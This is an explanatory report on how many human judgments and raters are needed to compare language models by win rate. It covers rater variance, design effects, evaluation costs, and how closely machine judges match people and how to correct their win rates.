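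The evidence for this advantage is mixed. Arena almost never had two judgments on the same prompt, so its variance includes disagreement between raters as well as differences between prompts. Adding disagreement between raters to the MT-Bench figure reduces the ratio from 1.5 to roughly 1.3. The margins were also not clearly larger on MT-Bench, where the median was 0.285, against 0.321 on Arena, and three of the 15 pairs had margins of 0.10 or less. However, Lee finds that with 100 judgments per pair, the typical lead was 9.3 standard errors on MT-Bench and 6.1 on Arena. A win on curated prompts may not carry over to users' actual requests, and Lee warns against using MT-Bench margins to plan an open-ended evaluation.

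### When fewer than 100 examples are enough

Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, reached the much more optimistic conclusion that 50 articles are enough to establish which of two models people prefer. Professional proofreaders ranked summaries by GPT-4, Flan-T5 and StableLM for 100 news articles from each of three collections. The researchers then drew 1,000 smaller samples from each hundred and checked whether the same model won as in the full hundred.

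Large margins explain most of the apparent conflict with Lee. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the proofreaders preferred GPT-4's summary to StableLM's 79% of the time. By Lee's rule, detecting a margin this large takes about 31 judgments, so 50 articles are more than enough.

The same collection contained a near-tie that 100 articles were too few to settle. StableLM beat Flan-T5 54% of the time, but detecting a true win rate of 54% takes about 1,640 judgments. When Shaib and colleagues asked the proofreaders to imagine monitoring the news for important world events, Flan-T5 won 53% of the time. Both results are close enough to 50% to be luck, although the researchers interpret the reversal as a change of preference with the task.

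Shaib and colleagues' resampling can't resolve such cases. It tests whether a smaller sample agrees with the full hundred articles, but if the worse model happens to win on those hundred, it will also win in most samples drawn from them. They also report that no sample of 50 reversed a winner, which is surprising for the 54% pair. If each article counts as one win, the model with 46 wins should lead in about one in six random samples of 50. Their advice is therefore sound for models that differ as much as GPT-4 and StableLM did, but not for near-ties.

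### Planning without knowing the margin

An evaluator usually doesn't know the margin in advance, so Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments to estimate it. In one example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot judgments, and the rule then gives 731 judgments for the full evaluation.

A pilot this small can be badly wrong. If a model wins 56% of 50 judgments, its true win rate could plausibly be from about 42% to 70%. At 70%, the evaluation would need only 66 judgments, while at 42% the other model would be better. A pilot can identify a very lopsided comparison, but it can't estimate a small margin.

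It's safer to first work out the smallest difference that would change the decision and base the calculation on that. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to testing AI programming systems, recommends this approach. If a company would switch models only for a win rate of at least 55%, it needs about 1,050 judgments, whatever the pilot's result.

The guide also warns that a significant result from a small study can be misleading about the size of a difference. Suppose the true win rate is 55% and the evaluator collects 100 judgments. Power is then only about 17%, and the observed win rate has to reach about 60% to be significant. Any significant win for the better model will therefore make its margin over 50% look at least twice as large as it is.

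### "No significant difference" does not mean "equally good"

A non-significant result can mean that the models are equally good or that the evaluation was too small to detect the difference. In the example with 100 judgments, people prefer one model 55% of the time, but about five in six evaluations would find no significant difference. Lee recommends calling such a comparison underpowered and reporting the smallest margin it could have detected.

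An evaluator needs an equivalence test to show that two models are about equally good. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own processing, uses a common version that consists of two one-sided tests. The evaluator first chooses a range of differences too small to matter, such as win rates from 45% to 55%. One test must then show that the true win rate is above 45%, and the other that it is below 55%.

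Showing that two models are about equally good takes about as many judgments as finding a difference between them. If the models are exactly equal, a 90% chance of showing that the win rate is between 45% and 55%, using two one-sided tests at the 5% level, requires about 1,080 judgments. A range of 48% to 52% requires about 6,800. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to claims that a compressed model is as accurate as the original. Its audit method labels a claim "underpowered for its own assertion" if the test was too small to support equivalence within two percentage points.

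The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports a typical near-tie, in which Nvidia's model won 28.2% of comparisons against a version of GPT-4, tied 46.6% and lost 25.2%. The report describes the model's win rates as "comparable or better" in most task categories. Excluding ties, the model's overall win rate is 52.8%. Detecting a true preference of that size would take about 3,450 decisive judgments, or about 6,500 in all, since nearly half the judgments were ties.

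Counting each tie as half a win lowers the same result to 51.5%, but the number of judgments needed is still about 6,500, because ties also make the win rate less variable. Applying the rule without adjusting for this gives about 12,000, which is too high.

All these numbers hold only if judgments are independent, meaning that the random error in one is unrelated to the error in any other. Lee checked whether judgments on the same prompt tended to agree and found almost no effect, but more than 99.9% of Arena prompts had only one judgment per pair of models. The check also didn't cover dependence between judgments by the same rater, whose tastes carry over from one item to the next. Even a correlation of 0.0001 among all judgments would raise the number needed to detect a 55% win rate from 1,051 to 1,174. At 0.001, no number would be enough, because more judgments can't average out an error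 they all share.

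## How many different people have to do the judging?

Comparing two closely matched models takes dozens of different raters, and sometimes hundreds. A rater who likes long answers will probably like them on every item, so an evaluator who collects another hundred judgments from that rater will learn little about other people's preferences.

### Judgments, ratings per item and raters

Three numbers are easy to confuse: the total number of judgments, the number of ratings per item (how many people judge the same item), and the number of raters (how many different people take part). Steen and Markert (2021) point out in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* that 100 texts with three ratings each could mean three people who judged every text or 300 people who judged one text each. Both evaluations have 300 judgments, but the one with 300 people gives a far better idea of what people in general prefer.

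Published evaluations often leave out the number of raters. Steen and Markert examined 95 human evaluations of summarising systems from 2017 to 2019, and only 26 included a full description of how the raters divided the work. In almost all of those 26, a few people judged everything. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) covers experiments from a 2019 language-processing conference, 28% of which didn't report the number of raters. Among the rest, the most common number of raters was three, as was the most common number of ratings per item.

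### Where the random error comes from

If an evaluator repeated an evaluation with new prompts and new people, the win rate would change for three reasons. Some prompts suit one model better than the other, and some raters prefer one model's style. The rest is noise, such as a rater wavering over a near-tie. If every rater does an equal share of the work, the three parts add up like this:

variance of the win rate = V_items / items + V_raters / raters + V_rest / judgments

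V_items measures how much the win rate varies from item to item, V_raters measures how much it varies from rater to rater, and V_rest covers all other variation. The standard error is the square root of their sum. Adding prompts reduces V_items and V_rest, but only adding raters reduces V_raters.

A rater's personal win rate is the share of items on which they prefer the model, measured over a very large number of items. Suppose these rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the overall win rate is 55%, about two thirds of raters have personal win rates between 45% and 65%. V_raters is 0.10², or 0.01. With five raters, the raters' part is 0.01 / 5 = 0.002, which gives a standard error of 4.5 points and a 95% range of about ±9 points, however many prompts the five people judge. With 65 raters, the average number in Cohere's evaluation of Command A, the range is about ±2.4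 points.

Another way to express the loss is the effective sample size, the number of independent judgments that would carry the same information. When the win rate is near 50%, a single judgment has a variance of 0.25. The raters' 0.01 is 4% of that, so two judgments by the same person have a correlation, ρ, of 0.04. If each rater makes m of the n judgments, then:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

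Statisticians call the denominator the design effect, an idea that *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) credits to Kish (1965). With 1,000 judgments from five raters, m is 200 and the design effect is 8.96, so the judgments are as informative as roughly 112 independent ones. The table gives the same calculation for larger pools, with one rating per item.

| Raters | Judgments each | Effective size of 1,000 judgments | 95% range of the win rate | Highest possible effective size |
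|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 112 | ±9.3 points | 125 |
| 20 | 50 | 338 | ±5.3 points | 500 |
| 65 | about 15 | 635 | ±3.9 points | 1,625 |
| 200 | 5 | 862 | ±3.3 points | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±3.1 points | no repeat judgments |

As the same people judge more items, the effective size approaches the limit in the last column, which is the number of raters divided by ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same formula to a machine judge that rates one item repeatedly, whose ratings can be extremely correlated. Ten ratings from the model with the most correlated ratings were equivalent to 1.116 independent ones, and twenty were equivalent to 1.123.

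This limit means that each margin requires a minimum number of raters. For 90% power at the 5% significance level, the number of raters must exceed about 10.5 × (standard deviation among raters / margin)². If the standard deviation is 10 points, that means at least 11 raters for a true win rate of 60%, 43 for 55% and 263 for 52%. These minimums apply only if each person can judge an unlimited number of items. Detecting a 55% win rate would take about 2,860 judgments with 65 raters, or about 1,280 with 200 raters. The latter is not far above the 1,050 that the sample-size rule gives for independent judgments.

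The calculation also assumes that all raters do equal shares of the work. If five of 65 raters make half of all the judgments and the other 60 share the rest, the pool is equivalent to only about 18 equally busy raters. This can easily happen on crowd platforms, where fast workers take as many items as they like. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, recommend equal shares for this reason. In their data from professional translators who judged machine translation, equal shares made the ranking of systems more stable for English to German but less stable for English to Chinese.

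### How much do raters really differ?

Nobody has a firm general figure for the variation among raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (July 2026) describes the size of such correlations in preference data as an open question. More recent evidence suggests that the assumed 10 points may be too low for creative work.

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates each compared 60 pairs of short stories. Each pair set a reasoning model, GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1, against an older or simpler model from the same company. One student preferred the reasoning model 36.7% of the time and another 80% of the time. Luck explains some of that gap, because a win rate based on 60 judgments has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The researchers fitted a statistical model to separate luck from differences in taste. Converted to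 percentage points, its estimates imply a standard deviation among raters of roughly 12 to 18 points, depending on which language models were compared.

With variation this large, seven raters were too few. GPT-5, at its automatic reasoning setting, won 60.0% of 140 judgments against GPT-4o. If those judgments were independent, the 95% range would be about 52% to 68%, entirely above 50%. The researchers also redrew the story pairs 10,000 times while keeping the same seven raters, and GPT-5 came out ahead in 99.9% of the draws. When they also allowed for differences between raters, the range widened to between 43% and 78%, so GPT-5 may not be the better writer. About 32 independent judgments would give a range that wide. By the formula above, a win rate of 60% needs at least 30 raters if their standard deviation is 17 points.

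The students seem to have disagreed because they valued different things, not because they were careless. All seven agreed on a few pairs where one story was clearly better, and most were consistent in what they valued. Some chose mainly by how engaging and authentic a story felt, while others weighed several qualities. Better instructions might reduce this variation, but they would also impose one idea of a good story.

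Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, re-examined their own benchmark and withdrew its ranking for the same reason. Eight language models had summarised Bangla sentences in one to five emojis, and three Bangla speakers had scored every model's emojis for 290 sentences from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 ratings. The usual analysis, which averages the three raters' scores and treats only the choice of sentences as random, found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the raters as a sample of possible raters, none of the 28 differences was significant.

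Dropping one of the three raters changed the winner in two of the three possible cases. Claude 3 Haiku came first without one rater and last without another. Much of the disagreement was about the number of emojis. One rater gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji, while another didn't reward extras. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters with the same 290 sentences, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough.

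These figures are hard to apply to ordinary win rates for two reasons. First, the three raters' average scores were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35, so some were much more generous than others. A side-by-side comparison removes differences in generosity, because a generous rater still has to pick one answer. In a win rate, V_raters measures the differences in taste that remain. Second, the models' emoji summaries were very close in quality, which makes any disagreement between raters matter more.

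Raters' tastes can average out well when the pool is larger and the systems differ more. Steen and Markert had 60 people judge the coherence and repetition of summaries written by four systems and by humans. Agreement on individual summaries was low. But when the researchers repeatedly split the judgments into two halves with no raters or documents in common, the systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the question and the scoring method.

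### When the same few people judge every time

If an evaluator recruits five new people for each evaluation, their tastes cause random error. One group may lean 4 points towards the model and the next 3 points against it, so the errors partly cancel when the evaluator averages the results. If the standard deviation among raters is 10 points, differences among raters give the average of ten such evaluations a standard error of 1.4 points.

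If the same five people judge all ten evaluations, that standard error stays at 4.5 points. Their leaning is the same in every evaluation, so it acts as a constant bias. The results may agree closely, and a developer could mistake this consistency for accuracy. If the five like bullet points more than most users do, every new version that adds bullet points will seem better, and a developer who always keeps the winner will gradually fit the model to five people's taste. Riley and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their search for stable methods, since a method can give nearly the same ranking every time and still be some way from the true one.

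A permanent panel has an advantage for measuring progress. When the same people compare each version of a model with the same baseline, any bias that affects both results equally cancels out of the difference. The bias doesn't cancel if the new version differs in a feature that the panel unusually likes or dislikes. A sensible compromise is to keep some raters for continuity, regularly replace the rest, and use a completely new group for important decisions.

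Even a large pool of raters can be consistently biased if its members have something in common. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, which both crowd workers and screened experts had judged. Switching from one pool to the other changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The ranking of the six models stayed the same, but two of them were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates that they had a 38% chance of swapping places. With ten models spread over the same range, the chance that at least one would change rank is 86%.

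According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, if a fraction f of judgments come from raters in a state that shifts their preferences by δ, the overall result moves by f × δ. For example, a 6-point shift in half of the judgments moves the win rate by 3 points. This shift does not depend on the number of raters.

### More items or more ratings per item?

An evaluator with a fixed number of judgments can spread them over many items or collect several on each of fewer items. Published advice conflicts on which is better. Riley and colleagues found that one rating per item works best, while researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology often recommend more than ten.

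Riley and colleagues worked with nearly 140,000 ratings of translated passages, most of them single sentences. Seven professional translators marked errors in the German translations and six in the Chinese, with three people rating each document. The researchers used these ratings to simulate many smaller studies and measured how often a repeated study would preserve the order of every pair of systems that had differed significantly the first time. Rating n documents once each consistently gave more stable rankings than rating n / 2 documents twice each. Steen and Markert reached the same conclusion for summaries. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* also cites Dorner and Hardt (2026), who showed mathematically that labeling new items can be better than labeling the same ones again, given a large enough budget and certain assumptions about two-way comparisons.

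Suppose an evaluator can pay for 1,000 judgments from 65 raters, and the win rate varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 20 points. By the variance formula, one rating on each of 1,000 items gives a 95% range of ±3.9 points. Ten ratings on each of 100 items gives a wider range, ±5.4 points, because the average covers fewer items. Differences between raters add the same variance in both designs, since the same 65 people take part. Extra ratings per item reduce that variance only if they come from new people.

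Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, studied a different kind of evaluation, in which models predict how people rated texts for qualities such as offensiveness or toxicity. They simulated a good model and a slightly worse one, then checked how many ratings it took to tell them apart. When they measured the average distance between a model's ratings and people's, they needed at least 25 ratings per item, even with 1,000 items.

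Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the work to ratings in categories, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". For every data set, at least one way of scoring the models gave a reliable comparison with a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer. The smallest sufficient total almost always involved more than ten ratings per item, and at that rate 1,000 ratings cover fewer than 100 items.

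Most of the conflict arises because the studies measure different things. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain that more items are generally better for matching the majority's verdict, while more ratings per item are better for capturing the range of opinion. One or two ratings of a comment can't test a model's prediction that 30% of people will find it offensive. A win rate is an average over all items, so one rating per item is enough. Homan and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. When they counted the items on which one model came closer than the other to people's average rating, more items with fewer ratings each worked better.

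An evaluator may still want to know how opinion divides on each item. Suppose a model's win rate is 60%. People might split 60 to 40 on every prompt, in which case different users may need different styles of answer. Or everyone might prefer the model on 60% of prompts and its rival on the other 40%, in which case the developer could look for the kinds of prompt on which the model loses. With one rating per item, the evaluator can't tell these two cases apart. With three, raters would be unanimous on about 28% of items in the first case and on all of them in the second.

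Reducing several ratings to a majority verdict can exaggerate a model's lead. If people favour a model 60 to 40 on every item, a majority of three independent raters will favour it on about 65% of items, and a majority of eleven on about 75%. A majority-vote win rate is therefore not comparable with one that counts every judgment separately.

Several ratings per item can also make sense when items are expensive. If an item costs c_item to prepare and each rating costs c_rating, the most economical number of ratings per item is about:

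√((c_item / c_rating) × (V_rest / V_items))

In the example with 65 raters, V_rest is five times V_items. The best number of ratings per item is then about two if an item costs as much as one rating, and four or five if it costs four times as much. Reusing the same prompts against several opponents spreads the cost of writing them, which lowers the best number of ratings. Repeated ratings are reasonable for OpenAI's GDPval, which has long professional tasks.

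### Keeping track of who gave which rating

Homan and colleagues treated all ratings as independent, which they list as a limitation. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), Pandita, Welty and colleagues tested how much this assumption matters. They created artificial evaluations by resampling items and ratings from real data, with or without keeping each person's ratings together. In each evaluation, they compared a model that matched human ratings with a copy in which they had randomly altered some responses.

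Ignoring who gave which rating made the evidence of a difference between the models look stronger than it was. The usual measure is the p-value, the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models were equally good. On one set of safety ratings, with 5,000 ratings and 30% of the copy's responses altered, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when the researchers ignored raters' identities and 0.045 when they kept track of them. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05, the second only slightly.

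The effect was larger for social media comments that people had rated for toxicity. The same group of people had rated all 20 comments in a batch, as is common on crowd platforms. When the simulation ignored the batches, 500 ratings were enough to detect the altered copy on seven of the eight measures. When it included them, four of those seven measures needed 2,500 ratings and the other three needed 1,000. The researchers tested no budgets between 250 and 500 ratings or between 1,000 and 2,500, so the fivefold increase for the four measures is approximate, and the true factor could be anywhere from two to ten.

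These figures don't carry over directly to win rates, because they come from ratings of safety and toxicity, and the simulated models predict people's ratings instead of writing answers for people to compare. The recommendation of ten or more ratings per item and the budget of about 1,000 both depend on that task. But in both kinds of evaluation, a person's ratings are related to one another, so an analysis that treats them as independent will overstate the evidence. Homan and colleagues think their method could be adapted to ratings of generated text, with a different measure for comparing the models.

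Steen and Markert simulated two equally good summarising systems, with 100 documents and three judgments per summary, and applied standard significance tests. In the worst case, the tests found a false difference at about eight times the intended rate of 5%. The error was greatest when a few people did all the judging.

The simplest remedy is to calculate a win rate for each rater and treat those rates as the data. Suppose five raters each judge 200 different items, and their win rates are 45%, 50%, 58%, 62% and 70%, an average of 57%. Treating the 1,000 judgments as independent gives a 95% range of ±3.1 points, which looks like a clear win. But the five rates have a standard deviation of 9.8 points, so the standard error of their average is 4.4 points. With only five rates, the standard deviation is uncertain, so the evaluator must also use a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96. The range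 is then about ±12 points, or 45% to 69%, and the model may well be worse than the other model.

For more complicated designs, Steen and Markert recommend mixed-effects models, which estimate the variation between items and between raters together. Either method requires a record of who made each judgment. Jha couldn't compare rater pools on HelpSteer2, a public collection of human ratings, because the published data don't identify the raters.

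A company may train a few experts to apply its own standard and care only about their verdict. It then isn't right to treat the raters as a sample from a wider population. Their shared leanings are part of the standard, so the narrower range is correct for the company's question. Training can also make raters more alike, so fewer are needed. The result shows which model better meets the company's standard, which users may not share.

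### A test with 1,900 raters

Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, collected enough data to see how a ranking changes as the number of raters grows. They compared seven text-to-speech systems in ten Indian languages. The 1,915 raters, all native speakers, listened to pairs of recordings of the same sentence and chose the better one. They made more than 120,000 comparisons, about 63 each on average. The researchers then checked how closely the rankings from smaller groups of raters matched the ranking from all of them.

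Reaching a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the full ranking took about 100 raters for seven systems and about 200 for five. Five systems needed more raters because the target is stricter for a short list. If two neighbours swap places, the correlation drops to 0.96 in a list of seven but to 0.90 in a list of five. With 200 raters, ranking five or seven systems also took about 1,000 different sentences, and ranking three took about 500.

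A ranking of chatbots could need more or fewer raters than the ranking of speech systems did. Most of the speech systems were far apart, with overall win rates from 19% to 70%, and large gaps are easy to detect. With 100 raters, the 95% ranges of the systems' scores were still about 21 points wide on average. Only five points separated the second and third systems, ElevenLabs v3 and Sonic 3, and even the full set of comparisons wasn't enough to distinguish them.

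The 100 to 200 raters were also spread over ten languages, or 10 to 20 per language if evenly divided. That was enough for one overall ranking, but the order of the middle systems changed from language to language. A separate result for Tamil or Marathi would require enough raters who speak that language, however large the whole pool is.

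## What does a human evaluation cost, and can machine judges make it cheaper?

An ordinary paid rater costs about 30 cents to a few pounds per judgment, while an expert can cost $50 or more. Detecting a 55% win rate might therefore cost about £2,400 with ordinary raters and over $50,000 with experts. Machine judges usually cost a few cents per judgment or less, but they disagree with people too often to replace most human judgments when two models are close.

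### Building a budget

Most of the cost is raters' time:

cost = judgments × (minutes per judgment / 60) × hourly pay × (1 + platform fee) / (share of work kept) + fixed costs

The fixed costs include screening and training raters and writing prompts.

Petrova and colleagues paid participants £9 an hour, and the median participant took about 15 minutes to chat with two models and compare them, which works out to £2.25 per comparison. By the sample-size rule, detecting a 55% win rate takes about 1,050 judgments, or £2,400, and detecting 52% takes about 6,600, or £15,000. These figures cover only pay. If the platform adds a fee of one third and the evaluator discards a tenth of the work, the £2,400 rises to about £3,500.

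Studies vary widely in how much work they discard. Petrova and colleagues used a small language model to flag participants who typed single words or pasted the same message repeatedly. They removed anyone who received three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study of how to simulate human feedback, kept only 16 of 34 raters.

Cheaper raters can cost more once unusable work is excluded. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers and local students decided whether the word "they" referred to one person or several. The crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples and the students $68.75. The students were more accurate, but the crowd workers were still cheaper per correct example ($0.60 against $0.85). The students became cheaper when the researchers counted only usable examples. They warn about the cost of poor vetting. Careless work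 is harder to spot in a win-rate evaluation, because a preference has no correct answer to check it against.

Recruiting more raters than seems necessary can also save money. In the earlier example, 200 raters needed about 1,580 fewer judgments than 65 raters to detect a 55% win rate. At £2.25 per judgment, that saves about £3,550 in pay, so recruiting the 135 extra raters is worthwhile if it costs less than about £26 per person.

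### What experts cost

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts took more than an hour on average to make each comparison, so the average judgment costs at least an hour's pay. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), a job board that collects listings from many platforms, gave typical pay of $35 to $150 an hour in early December 2026, with a median of $50. The recruiter Mercor's listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers people without a particular specialism $50 to $60 an hour to test and improve AI models.

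The table assumes one hour per expert judgment and leaves out fees and fixed costs.

| True win rate | Judgments needed | Ordinary raters, £2.25 each | Experts at $50 an hour | Experts at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 263 | £590 | $13,000 | $39,000 |
| 55% | 1,050 | £2,400 | $53,000 | $158,000 |
| 52% | 6,600 | £15,000 | $330,000 | $990,000 |
| 51% | 26,300 | £59,000 | $1.3 million | $3.9 million |

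GDPval's 1,980 judgments per model would cost about $99,000 at the median advertised rate.

Advertised pay is only a rough guide to the cost of human evaluation, because the listings cover many kinds of AI training work besides comparing answers, and they give the worker's pay, not the price the platform charges the developer. Rates also differ greatly between platforms. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found that one platform advertised $300 an hour and another $24. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* reported even higher offers for a few specialists.

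### Why costs rise as models improve

Better models produce longer and more complex work, which takes longer to judge. They also make mistakes that only specialists notice, and specialists charge more. Finally, the leading models are often close in quality, and detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many judgments. If the time per judgment and the hourly pay both double and the gap halves, the evaluation costs sixteen times as much.

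Dubois and colleagues paid raters $21 an hour in 2023, and judging 805 pairs of short answers cost $242. That is 30 cents a pair, which pays for about 52 seconds of a rater's time. An hour-long comparison by an expert on $50 an hour costs more than 150 times as much, but the work is very different, since nobody can properly check a spreadsheet or a legal memo in 52 seconds.

Delay can be as much of a problem as money. Mercor's listing specifies 10 to 20 hours a week. Fifty contractors working 15 hours a week each would take two to three weeks to complete 1,980 hour-long comparisons, and about nine weeks to complete 6,600. A developer that wants to choose between several versions of a model each week can't wait that long.

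Expert evaluations are also difficult to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on decisions that European executives face, notes that an organisation gradually loses access to the experts who took part. A new group would give somewhat different results, so adding newer models eventually means rerunning the whole study.

### What machine judges cost

A machine judge's price depends on how much text it reads and writes. Developers pay for text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on training models from preferences, gives the ingredients of the calculation, which amount to:

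cost = items × calls per item × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) × allowance for retries

An evaluator who shows the judge both orders of the answers needs two calls per item.

*Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) gives an example of the cost of judging an assistant that answers questions from company documents. The judge, GPT-4.1, reads about 3,000 tokens per answer at $3 per million and writes about 400 at $12 per million, so each judgment costs about 1.4 cents.

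Dubois and colleagues published one of the first direct price comparisons in 2023. They paid $6 for 1,000 simulated judgments, about a fiftieth of the human price. *JudgeLM* (2023) reported a cost of about $4,000 for 100,000 GPT-4 judgments. *Autorubric* (2026) used machine judges to check long research reports point by point, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) checked texts such as essays and chemistry answers against one criterion at a time.

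| Source | What each judgment covers | Price per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues (people, 2023) | Two short answers | $300 |
| Dubois and colleagues (machine, 2023) | Two short answers | $6 |
| *JudgeLM* (machine, 2023) | Answers to open-ended prompts | $40 |
| *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (machine, 2026) | One answer with its source documents | $14 |
| *Autorubric* (machine, 2026) | One point in a long report | $23 |
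| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (machine, 2026) | One text against one criterion | $0.37 to $4.11 |

A specialised judge in the last of these studies cost about one cent per 1,000 checks, but a check is less work than a full comparison of two answers. For evaluation in general, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives rough figures from earlier studies. Human raters cost over $1,000 and take several days for 1,000 evaluations, while a machine judge costs $10 to $50 and takes a few hours.

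Machine judging also gets more expensive as models improve. In *Autorubric*, the system with the longest reports was the most expensive to evaluate, and one of the two judges cost about six times as much as the other. The advertised price may not be the full cost. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* gives no cost for its machine labels, on the grounds that any specific number would be misleading. An evaluator still has to pay for some human judgments to find out whether a machine judge can be trusted.

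### How well do machine judges match people?

Machine judges agree closely with humans when they check objective facts, but much less when they predict preferences. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, experts and a machine judge checked work against lists of specific requirements, such as calculated values and required fields. The machine disagreed with the experts' majority on 3.8% of the requirements. The experts were almost unanimous, so the requirements usually had a clear right answer.

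People often disagree about which of two answers is better. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters 65% of the time, while the raters agreed with one another 66% of the time. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), the much newer GPT-5.2 matched human preferences in 68% of comparisons between language models. Because the studies used different data, we can't tell from them precisely how much judges have improved. But we can't expect a judge to agree with individual raters much more often than this when the raters disagree so much among themselves.

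*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models as judges on 20 data sets with human ratings. For ratings in categories, it measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-4o, one of the best judges, had an average kappa of 0.28, with a range from 0.84 on a set of ordinary instruction-following tasks to −0.24 on a set of conversations rated for safety. For ratings on a scale, its average correlation with people was 0.50.

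Bavaresco and colleagues also found that the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts, and they speculate that this is because non-experts rely more on surface features. The models agreed with people less on machine-written text, the kind that win rates compare, than on human-written text. The researchers left pairwise preferences for future work, and their models date from 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current judges. They recommend checking a judge against human ratings for each new task.

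A judge can also rank work well while giving badly wrong scores. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared newer models' marks with teaching assistants' marks on 56 student projects. Claude Opus 5.5's marks had the highest correlation with the assistants' marks, 0.74, but averaged 41 points lower out of 100. GPT-6 Sol's marks had a correlation of 0.61 and averaged 48 points lower. Equal harshness towards both answers cancels out in a side-by-side comparison, but harshness towards one model's style would still change the win rate.

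### A test for replacing raters

An agreement rate of 70% could be good or poor, depending on how often people agree. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the machine with individual raters. At least three people judge a shared set of items, usually 50 to 100, and the evaluator then follows these steps:

1. Set one rater aside.
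2. On each item, check whether the machine or that rater agrees better with the remaining raters.
3. Calculate how often the machine does at least as well as the rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the machine. Draws count for both.
4. Test whether the machine's share is higher than the rater's share minus an allowance for the machine's lower cost.
5. Repeat this for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The machine passes if it beats at least half of them.

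Whether a machine passes depends heavily on the allowance. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts, who are more expensive to replace. Suppose an expert does at least as well as the machine on 85% of items and the machine does at least as well as the expert on 75%. With an allowance of 0.2, the test requires evidence only that the machine's share is above 65%, so the machine can pass despite being the worse judge. With allowances above 0.3, almost every model passed on almost every data set, while below 0.05 almost none did. Passing therefore means that the machine is good enough given its lower cost, and evaluators can reasonably disagree about how good it needs to be.

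On eight of the ten data sets, at least one of the six models passed. None passed on MT-Bench, the data set most like a win-rate evaluation, in which experts chose between two conversations with chatbots. Adding examples to the prompt, asking for step-by-step reasoning and combining several judges did not produce a pass. But most MT-Bench items had only about two raters, so setting one aside left a single person's opinion as the standard. The models were also from 2024, and a newer one might do better.

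### Correcting machine judgments with human ones

An evaluator can use human and machine judges together. With a few human judgments, the evaluator can learn how a machine judge errs and correct a much larger number of machine judgments.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, start from the reason why a raw machine win rate is wrong. Let p be the true win rate. The judge is correct with probability q₀ when people prefer the model, and q₁ when they prefer its opponent. The machine's win rate, k, includes both the wins it identifies correctly and the losses it mistakes for wins:

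k = p × q₀ + (1 − p) × (1 − q₁)

For Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older judge, q₀ was about 0.78 and q₁ about 0.53 with one of the prompts. With those values, a model that people preferred only 45% of the time would get a machine win rate of 61% and wrongly appear to be clearly better than its opponent. Collecting more machine judgments would make the 61% estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

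Rearranging the formula gives the correction:

p = (k + q₁ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With these figures, (0.61 + 0.53 − 1) / (0.78 + 0.53 − 1) recovers about 45%. The evaluator estimates q₀ and q₁ from items that people have also judged.

A weak judge makes this correction unstable. Here the denominator is only 0.31, so an error of one point in k becomes an error of more than three points in p. Errors in q₀ and q₁ add to this. In the Bayesian part of the method, Gao and colleagues therefore draw 10,000 plausible combinations of k, q₀ and q₁ and calculate p for each. The average is the estimate, and the spread shows how uncertain it is.

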